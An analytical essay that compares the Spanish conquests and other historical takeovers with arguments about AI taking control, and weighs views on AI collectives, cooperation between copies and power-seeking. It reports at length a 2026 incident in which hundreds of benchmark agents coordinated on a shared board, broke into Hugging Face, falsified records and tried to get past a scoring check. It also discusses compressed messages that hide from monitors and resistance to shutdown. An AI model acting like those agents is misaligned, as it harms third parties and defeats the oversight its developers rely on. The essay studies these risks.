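Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books on the conquests and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. One of the eight, Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (first published in 2003), did much to change the question. Restall's later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, goes further. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review, it presents the siege as a war between local noble factions that Cortés and his captains did not control. HistoryNet summarises Restall's view as being that Cortés's one exceptional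 quality was that he survived.

The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Carballo, 2021) explains that the Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards and then joined them. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, knowledge of the country and a safe place to retreat to.

The Spaniards seem to have been more than junior partners in somebody else's war. The Tlaxcalans had not managed to capture Tenochtitlan before the Spaniards came, but the city fell within two years of their arrival. The Spaniards also ended up ruling Mexico, although they had supplied only about one per cent of the army. Kokotajlo asks why no ambitious local ruler exploited the divisions among the Spaniards, allied with one group against another and won.

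Carballo's partial answer is that the Tlaxcalans expected the Spaniards to rule as Aztec-era states usually did, by taxing defeated cities and leaving them to manage their own politics and religion. The Spaniards intended to rule much more directly. The Tlaxcalans won partial self-government for the rest of the century, but they had helped to install a kind of empire they had never seen. Anyone who hopes to use a powerful AI against a rival could make the same mistake by assuming that its goals match those of previous allies.

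### Horses, ships and printing presses

The historian Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds very little evidence for the popular story that the Aztecs lost because they took the Spaniards for gods. Cortés never wrote that anybody took him for a god. The story that the Aztecs thought he was the god Quetzalcoatl, returning from the east as prophesied, took shape only decades later. Much of it comes from young nobles who studied with Spanish friars, and Townsend suspects that they wanted to explain why their parents' generation had failed. The Aztecs did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god", but the word could also mean a more sinister kind of powerful being.

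According to Townsend, the Aztecs understood quite soon that their problem was technology. On open ground, a few riders with lances could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Cortés recorded the first death among his own men several weeks into the last campaign, after many battles. The Spaniards were much more vulnerable in narrow places, and lost between 400 and 600 men on the causeways when they fled Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo points out that many Spaniards exchanged their own armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, so Spanish armour may also have mattered less than Townsend thinks.

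She argues that the most important technology was the ship. Seven ships with men and supplies arrived in the middle of 1520 and three more in early 1521. When Cortés counted his forces that April, he had about 900 Spaniards, nearly twice as many as he had landed with, despite his losses. The ships also affected the allies, many of whom left after a Spanish defeat during the siege. Cortés reports that they came back just after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. They could see that the Spaniards had a supply of men and weapons that the Aztecs couldn't cut off. They had also seen what happened to those who refused an alliance, since Cortés had burned more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala made peace.

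News of the Aztecs also reached Europe. In 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec goldwork and other treasures at an exhibition in Brussels. The Aztecs still had no settled name for the Spaniards who had sent the treasures.

Townsend therefore believes that the Spanish victory was inevitable, and that if Cortés had failed, a later expedition would have succeeded. This supports premise 1, that the more capable party controls the fate of the less capable, but it only partly supports Kokotajlo's argument, in which a small force wins with a modest lead and little help from home. Townsend describes a large lead and a small force backed by a continent with shipyards, gunsmiths and printers. An AI that escaped from a laboratory with no supply of computers or helpers would lack comparable support.

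### The dispute over disease

Many people think smallpox decided the outcome of the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. EBSCO's reference article *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* states that the devastation left the Aztecs and others "unable to defend themselves". Soon after Kokotajlo published his argument, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that European diseases were the main cause of both conquests, and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with them. He pointed to Africa, where Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Incas. Africans already had resistance to European diseases, and Europeans there died, mainly of malaria, until they had quinine.

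Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso at all. He also argued that even a terrible epidemic would leave most of the invaders' success unexplained. If 500 men invade an empire of five million, they are outnumbered 10,000 to one, and they would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one if disease had already killed nine-tenths of the population.

Barnett thought this calculation missed the point because a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its power. Commanders die, nobody tends the crops and the survivors don't know whom to obey. The Inca case fits his argument well. An epidemic, usually thought to be smallpox, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro came, and the civil war began as a fight over the succession. Kokotajlo answered that nine-tenths was too high for deaths by the time of the conquests, and that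 the share was probably closer to half. Europe lost a comparable share of its people to the Black Death, but he knew of no European kingdom that a small band of foreigners took over as a result.

He first qualified his conclusion, adding to his article that it held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". Then he decided to read more history, and before starting he published his predictions with a probability for each. He chose an edition of William Prescott's 1840s histories of the two conquests.

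He had predicted, with 80% confidence, that he would come to think Cortés had more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without the disease. He did, and thought the chance might even be better than half. The Aztecs gathered much better intelligence about Cortés than he had expected. He had also guessed that steel armour was the most important technology, but afterwards he ranked horses first and added the small warships that the Spaniards built for the lake around Tenochtitlan, which may have been indispensable. He eventually read three large histories and withdrew his concession about chaos.

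Kokotajlo deserves credit for publishing predictions that could have proved him wrong, which few people who argue from history do. But he scored them himself, and some were vague. Prescott is also a poor source for settling this dispute. Kokotajlo was impressed that Cortés had ruled Mexico through Moctezuma for months before smallpox arrived. Townsend thinks Cortés invented most of that rule. Spanish law made it useful for him to claim that Moctezuma had submitted early and willingly, and she dates the emperor's arrest to April 1520, when the rival Spanish force arrived. If she is right, before the epidemic Cortés had only stayed in the city as a guest, seized Moctezuma and been driven out with the loss of hundreds of men. He won only after smallpox had spread, although by then he also had more ships and more allies.

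Townsend doesn't think disease was decisive, because it weakened the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies. This is a good point about the siege but less convincing about the century that followed. Disease may explain why the Spaniards kept power better than it explains how they won it, because the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans both went on dying in large numbers after the siege while more Spaniards kept arriving.

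### Societies that held out

Premise 1 would be in trouble if technologically stronger societies often failed to control weaker ones, and there are some well-known failures.

About 500 years before Columbus, Norse settlers from Greenland built a base in Newfoundland. They had iron weapons and ocean-going ships, and the people they met had neither. According to the sagas, the settlers left because fighting with the inhabitants persuaded them that they would never be safe there. Greenland had at most a few thousand Norse inhabitants, so it could not send the stream of men and supplies that reached Cortés.

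Some European expeditions failed. In 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell, a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near present-day Hong Kong. Some Spanish plans failed because someone on the other side had learned about Spain. The New York Review of Books recounts how Paquiquineo, a native of what is now Virginia who had spent four years in Cuba, returned in 1570 as the interpreter for a Jesuit mission. Once the ships had gone, he led a revolt that killed all but one of the Europeans. Philip II of Spain then cancelled further exploration of that coast.

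The Mapuche of Chile, whom the Spaniards called Araucanians, held out for much longer. Far Outliers' *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (2012), an extract from Restall's *Seven Myths*, describes how they resisted conquest into the nineteenth century. They killed a Spanish governor in 1553, and after another rising in 1598, by which time they had learned to fight on horseback, they destroyed the Spanish towns in southern Chile. They had no emperor to kidnap and no capital to besiege, so winning over or defeating one Mapuche group did not give the Spaniards control of the rest.

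Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Emperor Menelik II had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from Europeans, including the Italians, and he had about 100,000 men against fewer than 20,000. Japan had even more time to prepare. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and its leaders knew that Britain had recently defeated China. After reformers took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Japan rebuilt its army and industry on Western lines, and it defeated Russia in 1905.

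A defender of premise 1 could fairly say that Ethiopia was not the less capable party at Adwa, since it had similar weapons and far more soldiers. But if we keep redefining capability in this way, "more capable" could end up meaning "won", and the premise would be true by definition. It is more useful to ask how Ethiopia and Japan closed the gap. They had decades to buy, copy and learn, while the Aztecs' whole war lasted about two years. In that time the Aztecs made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, and they captured a cannon but sank it in the lake because they had no powder for it.

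A society that closes the gap once can still be conquered later. Italy invaded Ethiopia again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country within a year.

### Famous victories and slow conquests

People remember Cortés because he won, so the famous cases could make conquest look easier than it was. Kokotajlo denies that he picked his examples unfairly, noting that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. He had also never heard of Afonso before the day he wrote the article. He predicted from the Aztec and Inca cases that there would be a similar story from about the same time, searched for one, and found Afonso's.

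This is decent evidence that the two American conquests were not a fluke, but Kokotajlo was searching for successes. A proper test would list every expedition of the period and count how many failed. When a listener at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died of hunger or something similar, and said he did not know about the rest of the world. Not every failure would count against his argument. Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought under Cortés, led a disastrous expedition to the northern Inca lands in 1534, but Dyck's account blames the snow of the Andes and a rival Spaniard who had got there first.

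How much this selection matters depends on the claim. Kokotajlo says only that such conquests are occasionally possible, and a few examples are enough to show that. Premise 1 is a general statement, so the failures count against it. For AI, though, even an occasional success might be bad enough. If 20 AIs each made one attempt to take control, and each attempt had a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That assumes the attempts are independent, which they probably wouldn't be, because people would learn from the early failures.

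Conquest was also slower than the famous dates suggest. Spain did not fully dominate Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. In the meantime Manco, the Inca ruler whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Restall thinks Manco's siege of Cuzco in 1536 would probably have destroyed Pizarro's forces if other Andeans had not fought for the Spaniards. ICT, a Native American news outlet, notes in its article on Restall that the Spaniards took decades to control even the core areas of Mexico and Peru. In 1847, the Maya in Yucatán pushed the colonial frontier back to where it had been in the sixteenth century.

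In the extract on Far Outliers, Restall adds that for centuries most native people under Spanish rule lived in their own communities, worked their own fields and obeyed their own elders. The Spaniards allowed this largely because they depended on native farmers for food. Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people well for much the same reason.

When a critic raised the slow pace of conquest, Kokotajlo replied that the important date is when the residents lose any realistic chance of driving the invaders out, even if the worst consequences come a century later. He seems right, and the date may be hard to recognise at the time, since many Tlaxcalans must have thought in 1521 that they had just won.

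### The same history in arguments about aliens

Writers on extraterrestrial life have drawn on these encounters for more than a century. H. G. Wells opened *The War of the Worlds* (1898) by comparing the Martian invasion with what European settlers had done to the Tasmanians. A 1960 Brookings Institution report for NASA warned that confident societies had sometimes disintegrated after meeting unfamiliar ones. In 2010 Stephen Hawking advised against trying to attract aliens' attention, saying that a visit from them might turn out as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans.

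The anthropologist Kathryn Denning, who studies how scientists think about extraterrestrial intelligence, argues that people who use history to predict alien contact rely on simplified versions of a few famous episodes, above all Columbus and Cortés. She thinks we learn more from these stories about the people who choose them than about aliens. Their version of Cortés is often the one that historians such as Restall have spent decades correcting. The circumstances also differ, since the most likely form of contact is a radio signal from many light years away, and Cortés had to be physically present to take Tenochtitlan.

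Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman made a related complaint in a 2011 article, *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* They observed that many discussions assume a single scenario that comes from the author's own hopes or fears. They instead listed a wide range of scenarios, some good for humanity, some neutral and some catastrophic. Aliens might share what they know, ignore us, or harm us by accident. The three also questioned whether aliens would be expansionist, because a civilisation that grew as fast as it could might use up its resources and collapse before reaching anyone.

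When Geoffrey Hinton or Jacob Coxon likens AI to aliens, many listeners are frightened because they already believe that advanced visitors are dangerous, largely because of Columbus and Cortés. Somebody who is persuaded by both the conquests and the alien comparison has therefore probably counted the conquests twice as evidence.

### What AI would share with the conquerors

Cortés and Pizarro had to cross an ocean, but AI is already in use inside the society it might take over. The closest historical match is probably the East India Company, a British trading firm that had done business in Bengal for about a century before it fought the region's ruler at Plassey in 1757. Its commander, Robert Clive, had around 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against about 50,000. He had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's generals, who kept his large part of the army out of the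 battle. By 1765 the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

The company knew whom to approach because it had been in Bengal for so long. An AI that handled a government's messages or a firm's accounts could know even more about who was discontented. But Bengal's ruler could not read the company's letters, test copies of Clive in a mock battle, or retrain him. AI companies can do something like all three with their models, though imperfectly.

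| Factor | What it did in these encounters | Does AI have an equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Disease immunity | Smallpox killed Aztecs and Tlaxcalans but relatively few Spaniards. Malaria kept European armies out of much of Africa. | Yes. AI can't catch human diseases, so a pandemic would weaken only people. It would also kill the workers who keep AI's computers running, as long as AI needs them. |
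| Local allies | They made up about 99% of Cortés's army and saved Pizarro's men at Cuzco. | Probably. Companies and states already compete to use AI, and some might accept its help against a rival. |
| Better information | Pizarro knew how Cortés had won, and the Incas had not heard of him. Paquiquineo used what he had learned about Spaniards against them. | Partly. AI learns from a vast record of human behaviour, but people can test AI models and have had plenty of warning. |
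| Reinforcements | Ten ships reached Cortés in about a year. The Norse in Newfoundland could expect very little help. | Yes, if AI can get computers to run more copies on. People control nearly all of them at present. |
| Weapons | Horses and lake warships gave the Spaniards an advantage that the Aztecs could not match in two years. | Not yet of its own. AI would have to design weapons, take over existing ones or persuade people to use them. |
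| Starting inside the other society | The East India Company had a century to learn Bengal's politics. Cortés entered Tenochtitlan as a guest. | Yes, and more completely than any conqueror. But its makers can also watch it and change it. |
| Time for the weaker side to learn | Ethiopia and Japan had decades. The Aztecs had about two years. | It depends on how fast AI improves, and on whether people can use some AIs to keep up with others. |

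## Whether AIs would act as a group with aims of its own

A species or a civilisation can be a party to a conflict because it has many members who share knowledge and some common purpose. AI can easily have many members, since a company can run a million copies of one model. It is less clear how much knowledge the copies would share, or whether they would have the same aims.

Premise 3 is that AIs will act as agents and cooperate enough to count as one party. A party can be quite disunited, as long as its members work with each other more readily than they side with the opponent. The loggers, farmers and hunters who drove back the gorillas had no common plan, and some of them were rivals, but this didn't help the gorillas because no human faction wanted them as allies. In Mexico both sides were divided, but only the Spaniards managed to exploit the other side's quarrels.

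### AI as a tool, an institution or a service

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool and that people can keep it that way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they criticise both optimists and pessimists for treating AI as "akin to a separate species". They compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but have no aims of their own.

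Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People get most of their power from technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to it in the same way. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. But they think a capable system is dangerous only if it also gains power, and that people can prevent this with ordinary engineering. A company can give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. They expect companies to do this mostly out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

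They also expect people to have decades to adapt. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

Scott Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals are slow to buy prediction software, for example, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly on their own initiative. The users who matter most in their forecast are AI companies, governments and armed forces. This is a good reply, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

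The two sides also disagree about control. Alexander and his colleagues think that monitoring and restricted access will work while AI is close to human level. Against a much more capable AI, they say, these measures would be like relying on a secure web connection for protection from the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. The CIA has good computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. This comparison explains why a company should care about an AI's aims. But an agency with one spy is in a very different position from one whose whole staff works for the enemy, and the comparison doesn't explain why many AIs would have the same aims.

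In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that a language model is a new way for people to use what other people have written and learned. They see it as the latest in a series that includes writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies. On this account, it makes no more sense to ask whether a model will turn against humanity than to ask whether a library will.

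Calling AI a cultural technology describes well what a model learns from text. But markets and bureaucracies are less reassuring examples of such technologies than libraries, because a bureaucracy can pursue a policy that none of its officials would have chosen. A company is also a social technology, and it has interests that it defends in court. AI could therefore be a party to a conflict even if it is a cultural technology. Developers now also train models to carry out tasks by using computers, which makes them less like libraries.

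The engineer K. Eric Drexler expected AI to take the form of many separate services. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI systems that could together do any task at a superhuman level, including developing new services, without forming a single mind. For example, a program could translate better than any human and have no aim beyond translating the text it is given. Agents would be only one product among many, and AI could speed up its own development without them. Drexler also argues that a group of superintelligent advisers would find it hard to collude against their users, because collusion is fragile and people can easily disrupt it. He concedes that services could help somebody build a dangerous agent, and that more study is needed on how to stop a system of services from behaving like an agent.

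By 2026 the industry looked rather different from this. A few general-purpose models did the work of thousands of services, so a "service" was often limited by little more than its instructions. Long-running agents had also become common in AI companies' own work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that poor reliability was a major barrier to useful agents. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel on a single set of tests, many of them for several days. By then the claim in premise 3 that AIs will be agents was largely true, at least for work on computers, but that does not settle whether they would act together.

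### Ngo's collective AGI

Richard Ngo, who gave the "second species" argument its name, thinks the danger may come from a group of AIs. In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), he notes that humans overtook chimpanzees collectively, through culture. He expects something similar with AI, because whoever trains an AGI will want to copy it to get more work done, and copies producing new knowledge will do better if they can share it. He calls the result a collective AGI, meaning many AIs that work together much as people do.

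A collective AGI differs from Drexler's services in three ways. Its members are much alike, and may begin as exact copies. Each is generally intelligent, so any member can take over another's job. Each could also have large-scale goals, whereas a translation service has none. Unlike a single AI made of many parts, a collective AGI is not trained as a whole towards one objective, so its members cooperate only if their own incentives lead them to.

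Ngo thinks a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AI of the same overall ability, since its members may pursue different goals. But he sees ways in which a collective could be worse. Competition between members could push the group into dangerous behaviour that no member intended, as competition between companies has made the world more dangerous for chimpanzees. A collective could also reorganise itself far more easily than a single mind could rebuild its own brain. And it would be harder to retrain, because when one member tries a new skill and disrupts the others, the group's results get worse, so training discourages the skill even if it would have been useful.

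Ngo saw a possible advantage for people in that members of a collective have to send each other messages, which people might be able to read. Limiting the messages to a low rate might make this easier. A commenter objected that AIs short of space would compress their messages, and well-compressed text looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the method.

### Whether copies would cooperate

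The case for cooperation is that two copies of a model have the same training, and so presumably the same goals. If their goal is to preserve a certain forest, both are working towards the same outcome, and either can hand the work to the other. But if each copy's goal is a high score for itself, the goals match only in wording. One copy's score is worth nothing to the other, and the two may have reason to compete, like two hungry people who both want the last loaf.

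Copies might cooperate even when they are selfish, because they can predict each other. Suppose that two AIs must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or to betray the other. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both betray they get 1 each. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Betrayal pays better whatever the other does, so two selfish strangers would probably end up with 1 point each. But an AI that faces its own copy may expect the copy to reason as it does. If p is the probability that they choose alike, cooperating brings an expected

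3p

points and betraying brings

p + 5(1 − p).

Cooperating is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither AI's choice causes the other's. For premise 3, it matters only whether AIs would actually reason this way.

Communication also helps copies act as a group. They can exchange messages far faster than people can, and they can probably say a lot in a few words because each already knows what the others know.

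The case against cooperation is that companies sell copies to customers who want different things. One copy may bargain for the buyer of a house while another bargains for the seller, and each does its job by getting a better price at the expense of the other's client. Their owners also have reasons to keep information from each other. Copies that start out identical become less alike as they work, since each remembers different events. After a week, p might be well below 71%. One commenter on Ngo's essay listed nine degrees of similarity between AIs, from identical to different in design, and the AIs of rival companies are near the least similar end. An AI also may not know that it is dealing with a copy, since anyone can claim to be one.

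Which case is stronger depends on whether the copies have goals beyond their instructions. Opposing lawyers fight for their clients, but they may still defend their profession together if somebody threatens it. Similarly, if copies treat their instructions as a job, and training has given them a further goal they all share, they could compete with each other and still take the same side against people. If they have no further goals, they would have only their instructions to unite around.

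### Experiments on groups of models

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether a group of language models can develop a convention that nobody gave it. In the experiment, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, they repeatedly paired models at random from groups of 24 to 200. Each model in a pair picked a letter from a list. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model had access only to its own last few rounds, and the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

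The whole group still settled on one letter. Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual models with no history showed no preference between them. So the group had a bias that its members lacked, and testing one model at a time would have missed it. A few models that always chose another letter could also make the rest switch.

This experiment shows that models can coordinate when they have no reason not to, since it matters little which letter they settle on. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran a harder test in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), which examined whether models will give something up for one another. In their game, a player can give away some of its money, and the recipient gets twice the amount given. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its own money while the others give. The most successful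 players passed their strategies on to a new generation.

Groups made up only of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to be generous and scored much higher than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than groups of GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs with the same model. Being copies of one model was therefore not enough to make the players cooperate, and their cooperation depended a good deal on which model it was. These models are now old, and they were playing short games for points.

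### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group formed by accident. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some of the exercises were impossible, but the agents had not been told this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises.

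An agent stuck on one of these found it could leave messages in a system all the agents used to install software, and it asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into its servers and copied some private data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

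The agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. They had soon worked out how to calculate any flag, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the program worked so they could get past this check. OpenAI's version made no such check, and they could have passed by handing in the flags.

METR had AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and label each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the labels in detail.

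| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

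So the agents shared a purpose, but it came from their circumstances. Each was trying to pass its own exercise, they all faced what they took to be the same obstacle, and one trick would have worked for all of them. The copies in the house sale example have no such reason to cooperate.

Some agents did more for the others than self-interest required. Agents nearing the end of their run passed on their notes, and several ran experiments that would probably ruin their own exercise but might teach the others something. METR found hardly any explicit trading of favours, and did not notice agents leaving the shared work to others. But many of the agents that sacrificed their own exercise believed they had already failed it, because they had seen their flag too early. One reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero", so the sacrifice was rational. Another agent, which had invented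 a way to send back information about the scoring program, calculated that a bolder version put its own exercise at too much risk, and deleted that version minutes before handing in its work.

### A culture that lasted five days

The message board is better evidence for Ngo's idea of a collective than any laboratory experiment so far. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that founded it handed its own research to a newcomer that had the same exercise and much more time. The newcomer became the main organiser, and while active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents invented rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing risky plans. One agent set up a private mailbox that no others used. Five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. When agents began to worry about impersonation, some started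 signing their messages cryptographically.

This is cumulative culture at high speed, and METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even one that ran for a long time, probably could not have reached. The culture also preserved mistakes, such as the false belief about the scoring program. That belief came from a published paper about ExploitGym, newcomers learned it from the board, and hundreds of agents worked for days to get around a check that didn't exist.

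The group was also often disorganised. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied.

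Such misgivings rarely changed what the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to OpenAI, another had stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission.

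That readiness to take orders matters for premise 3 because a group of AIs might acquire a common purpose from one confident member, even if training gave them no shared goal. It would also make the group easier to hijack, perhaps by a person who had learned to write like an agent. OpenAI believes the habit of contacting other agents came from training models to work in teams, and it is now training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

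### What the agents did not want

Nothing in either account suggests that the agents had an aim beyond the test. They did not try to keep themselves running or gain control over people. They worked hard to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of those METR studied succeeded on a small scale. But the reasoning METR saw was about fooling the scoring program. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive humans, though it warns that its AI-run searches could have missed stronger ones. The attack faded after many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something external had shut them down.

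The circumstances also made it easier for the agents to act as a group. Nearly all of them were working on the same kind of problem for the same company, and one model did most of the damage, although copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. OpenAI had left off many of its usual safeguards, and it later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when run with its commercial product's instructions and software. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, though many of the others may never have found the board. Nobody has seen whether agents with different owners and conflicting instructions would join forces in the same way.

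Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, can point out that basic precautions were missing in this incident. The agents shared a system that did not keep them apart, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Critics can answer that one of the world's leading AI companies failed to take those precautions. The incident counts more heavily against Drexler's position, because hundreds of agents pursued a joint project that no person had assigned, even though each had a narrow exercise and a limited budget. His advice on preventing collusion still seems sound, since a mixture of different models with no shared message board would have found it much harder to organise.

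If AIs were divided, people might learn of a plot from the AIs that disapproved of it, as Cortés learned about the Aztecs from their enemies. That did not happen in the July 2026 attack. METR searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six agents that even considered alerting a human, none of which did. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. A few raised the alarm on the message board instead. Companies could give agents an easy way to report each other and reward them for using it, but even the agents that refused to join this attack told nobody outside the group.

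## Why a more capable group might harm a weaker one

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to pass a test and had no hostility towards the company. Premise 4, that the aims of AIs will conflict with human interests, likewise requires no ill will. But a difference in aims is not enough for conflict, since a farmer and a shopkeeper want different things and usually deal with each other peacefully. AIs with different aims would be dangerous only if pursuing those aims harmed people and no bargain or change of plan served the aims better.

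### Four routes to harm

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, finds that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence trace the danger to indifference and reject the idea of a robot uprising. Few researchers expect machines to kill people out of malice, as film robots usually do, because a machine would have no reason to hate anyone unless the way it was made gave it one.

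People who clear a forest for farmland are indifferent to the gorillas in this sense. An AI that covered the land with power stations and data centres could likewise make the planet unliveable without having any plans about people.

Competition for resources differs from indifference because the stronger party gains when the weaker party has less. The conquistadors wanted the Aztecs' gold, land and labour. An AI might want the electricity that people use. The two often overlap, as they did for the gorillas, who lived on land that farmers wanted. Pollution is an example of indifference without competition, because nobody gains from the damage and a stronger party that cared even a little might stop it.

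Finally, a more capable group might harm a weaker one to remove a possible threat. In 1281 Edward I of England ordered that all the wolves be killed in several western counties, where they took sheep and deer. Wolves could never have taken over England, but they did enough damage to be worth killing. An AI might see people as a similar threat if they could switch it off, retrain it or build a rival to it. This complicates any plan to stay safe by keeping control of AI, because the means of control would give it a reason to attack people.

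Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in an essay against fears that AI will cause human extinction, soon after many AI experts signed a public statement on that risk in May 2023. They list three ways in which one species has wiped out another, none of which requires intelligence: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three-quarters of all species, including many that were more intelligent than plants.

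Richards and colleagues argue that none of the three applies to current AI, because people supply its energy, chips and everything else it runs on. They think a superintelligence would presumably notice this and try to preserve humanity. They accept that this protection would end if machines ran the mines, ships, power plants and chip factories by themselves, but they expect that to take a long time and to give people many chances to step in. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply to arguments of this kind that safety methods may take even longer to develop, and they compare waiting for clear danger to buying a fire extinguisher "when your house is already aflame".

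An AI's dependence on people would also protect them less than it seems to. An AI that needed miners and electricians would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to let them decide anything.

### Power as a means to other ends

Stuart Russell uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee to show why an AI might treat people as a threat. The robot can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

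Having a reason is not the same as having a good enough one. Let V be how much the robot values finishing its task, and p the amount by which interfering with the switch would raise its chance of finishing. Let c be the value it places on whatever it would sacrifice by interfering, such as its owner's goodwill. Interfering is worthwhile if

pV > c.

If the robot is weak, interfering will probably backfire, so p is negative and the robot is better off leaving the switch alone. If it wants only one cup of coffee, V is small and almost any other concern will outweigh it. The danger comes from a capable AI with a goal it can never finish, such as proving as many theorems as possible. Then V is enormous, and even a tiny positive p is enough to make interfering worthwhile unless the AI cares just as strongly about something else.

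The same reasoning applies to money, computers and allies, which would help with theorems, coffee or nearly any other goal. In 2008 the researcher Steve Omohundro described these tendencies as basic drives that most advanced AIs would have, and Nick Bostrom later developed the idea. Suppose an AI must choose between a door that leads to one room and a door that leads to three. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the four rooms, it will choose the door to three rooms three times out of four. Power similarly keeps more outcomes within reach. Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved a general version of this in 2021. Their proof assumes perfect planners whose goals are in effect drawn at random, and no one makes AIs that way.

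The Hugging Face attack was a small real example. Many of the agents joined it partly to get passwords or shared infrastructure, although they ultimately wanted only a pass.

### Whether intelligence brings an urge to dominate

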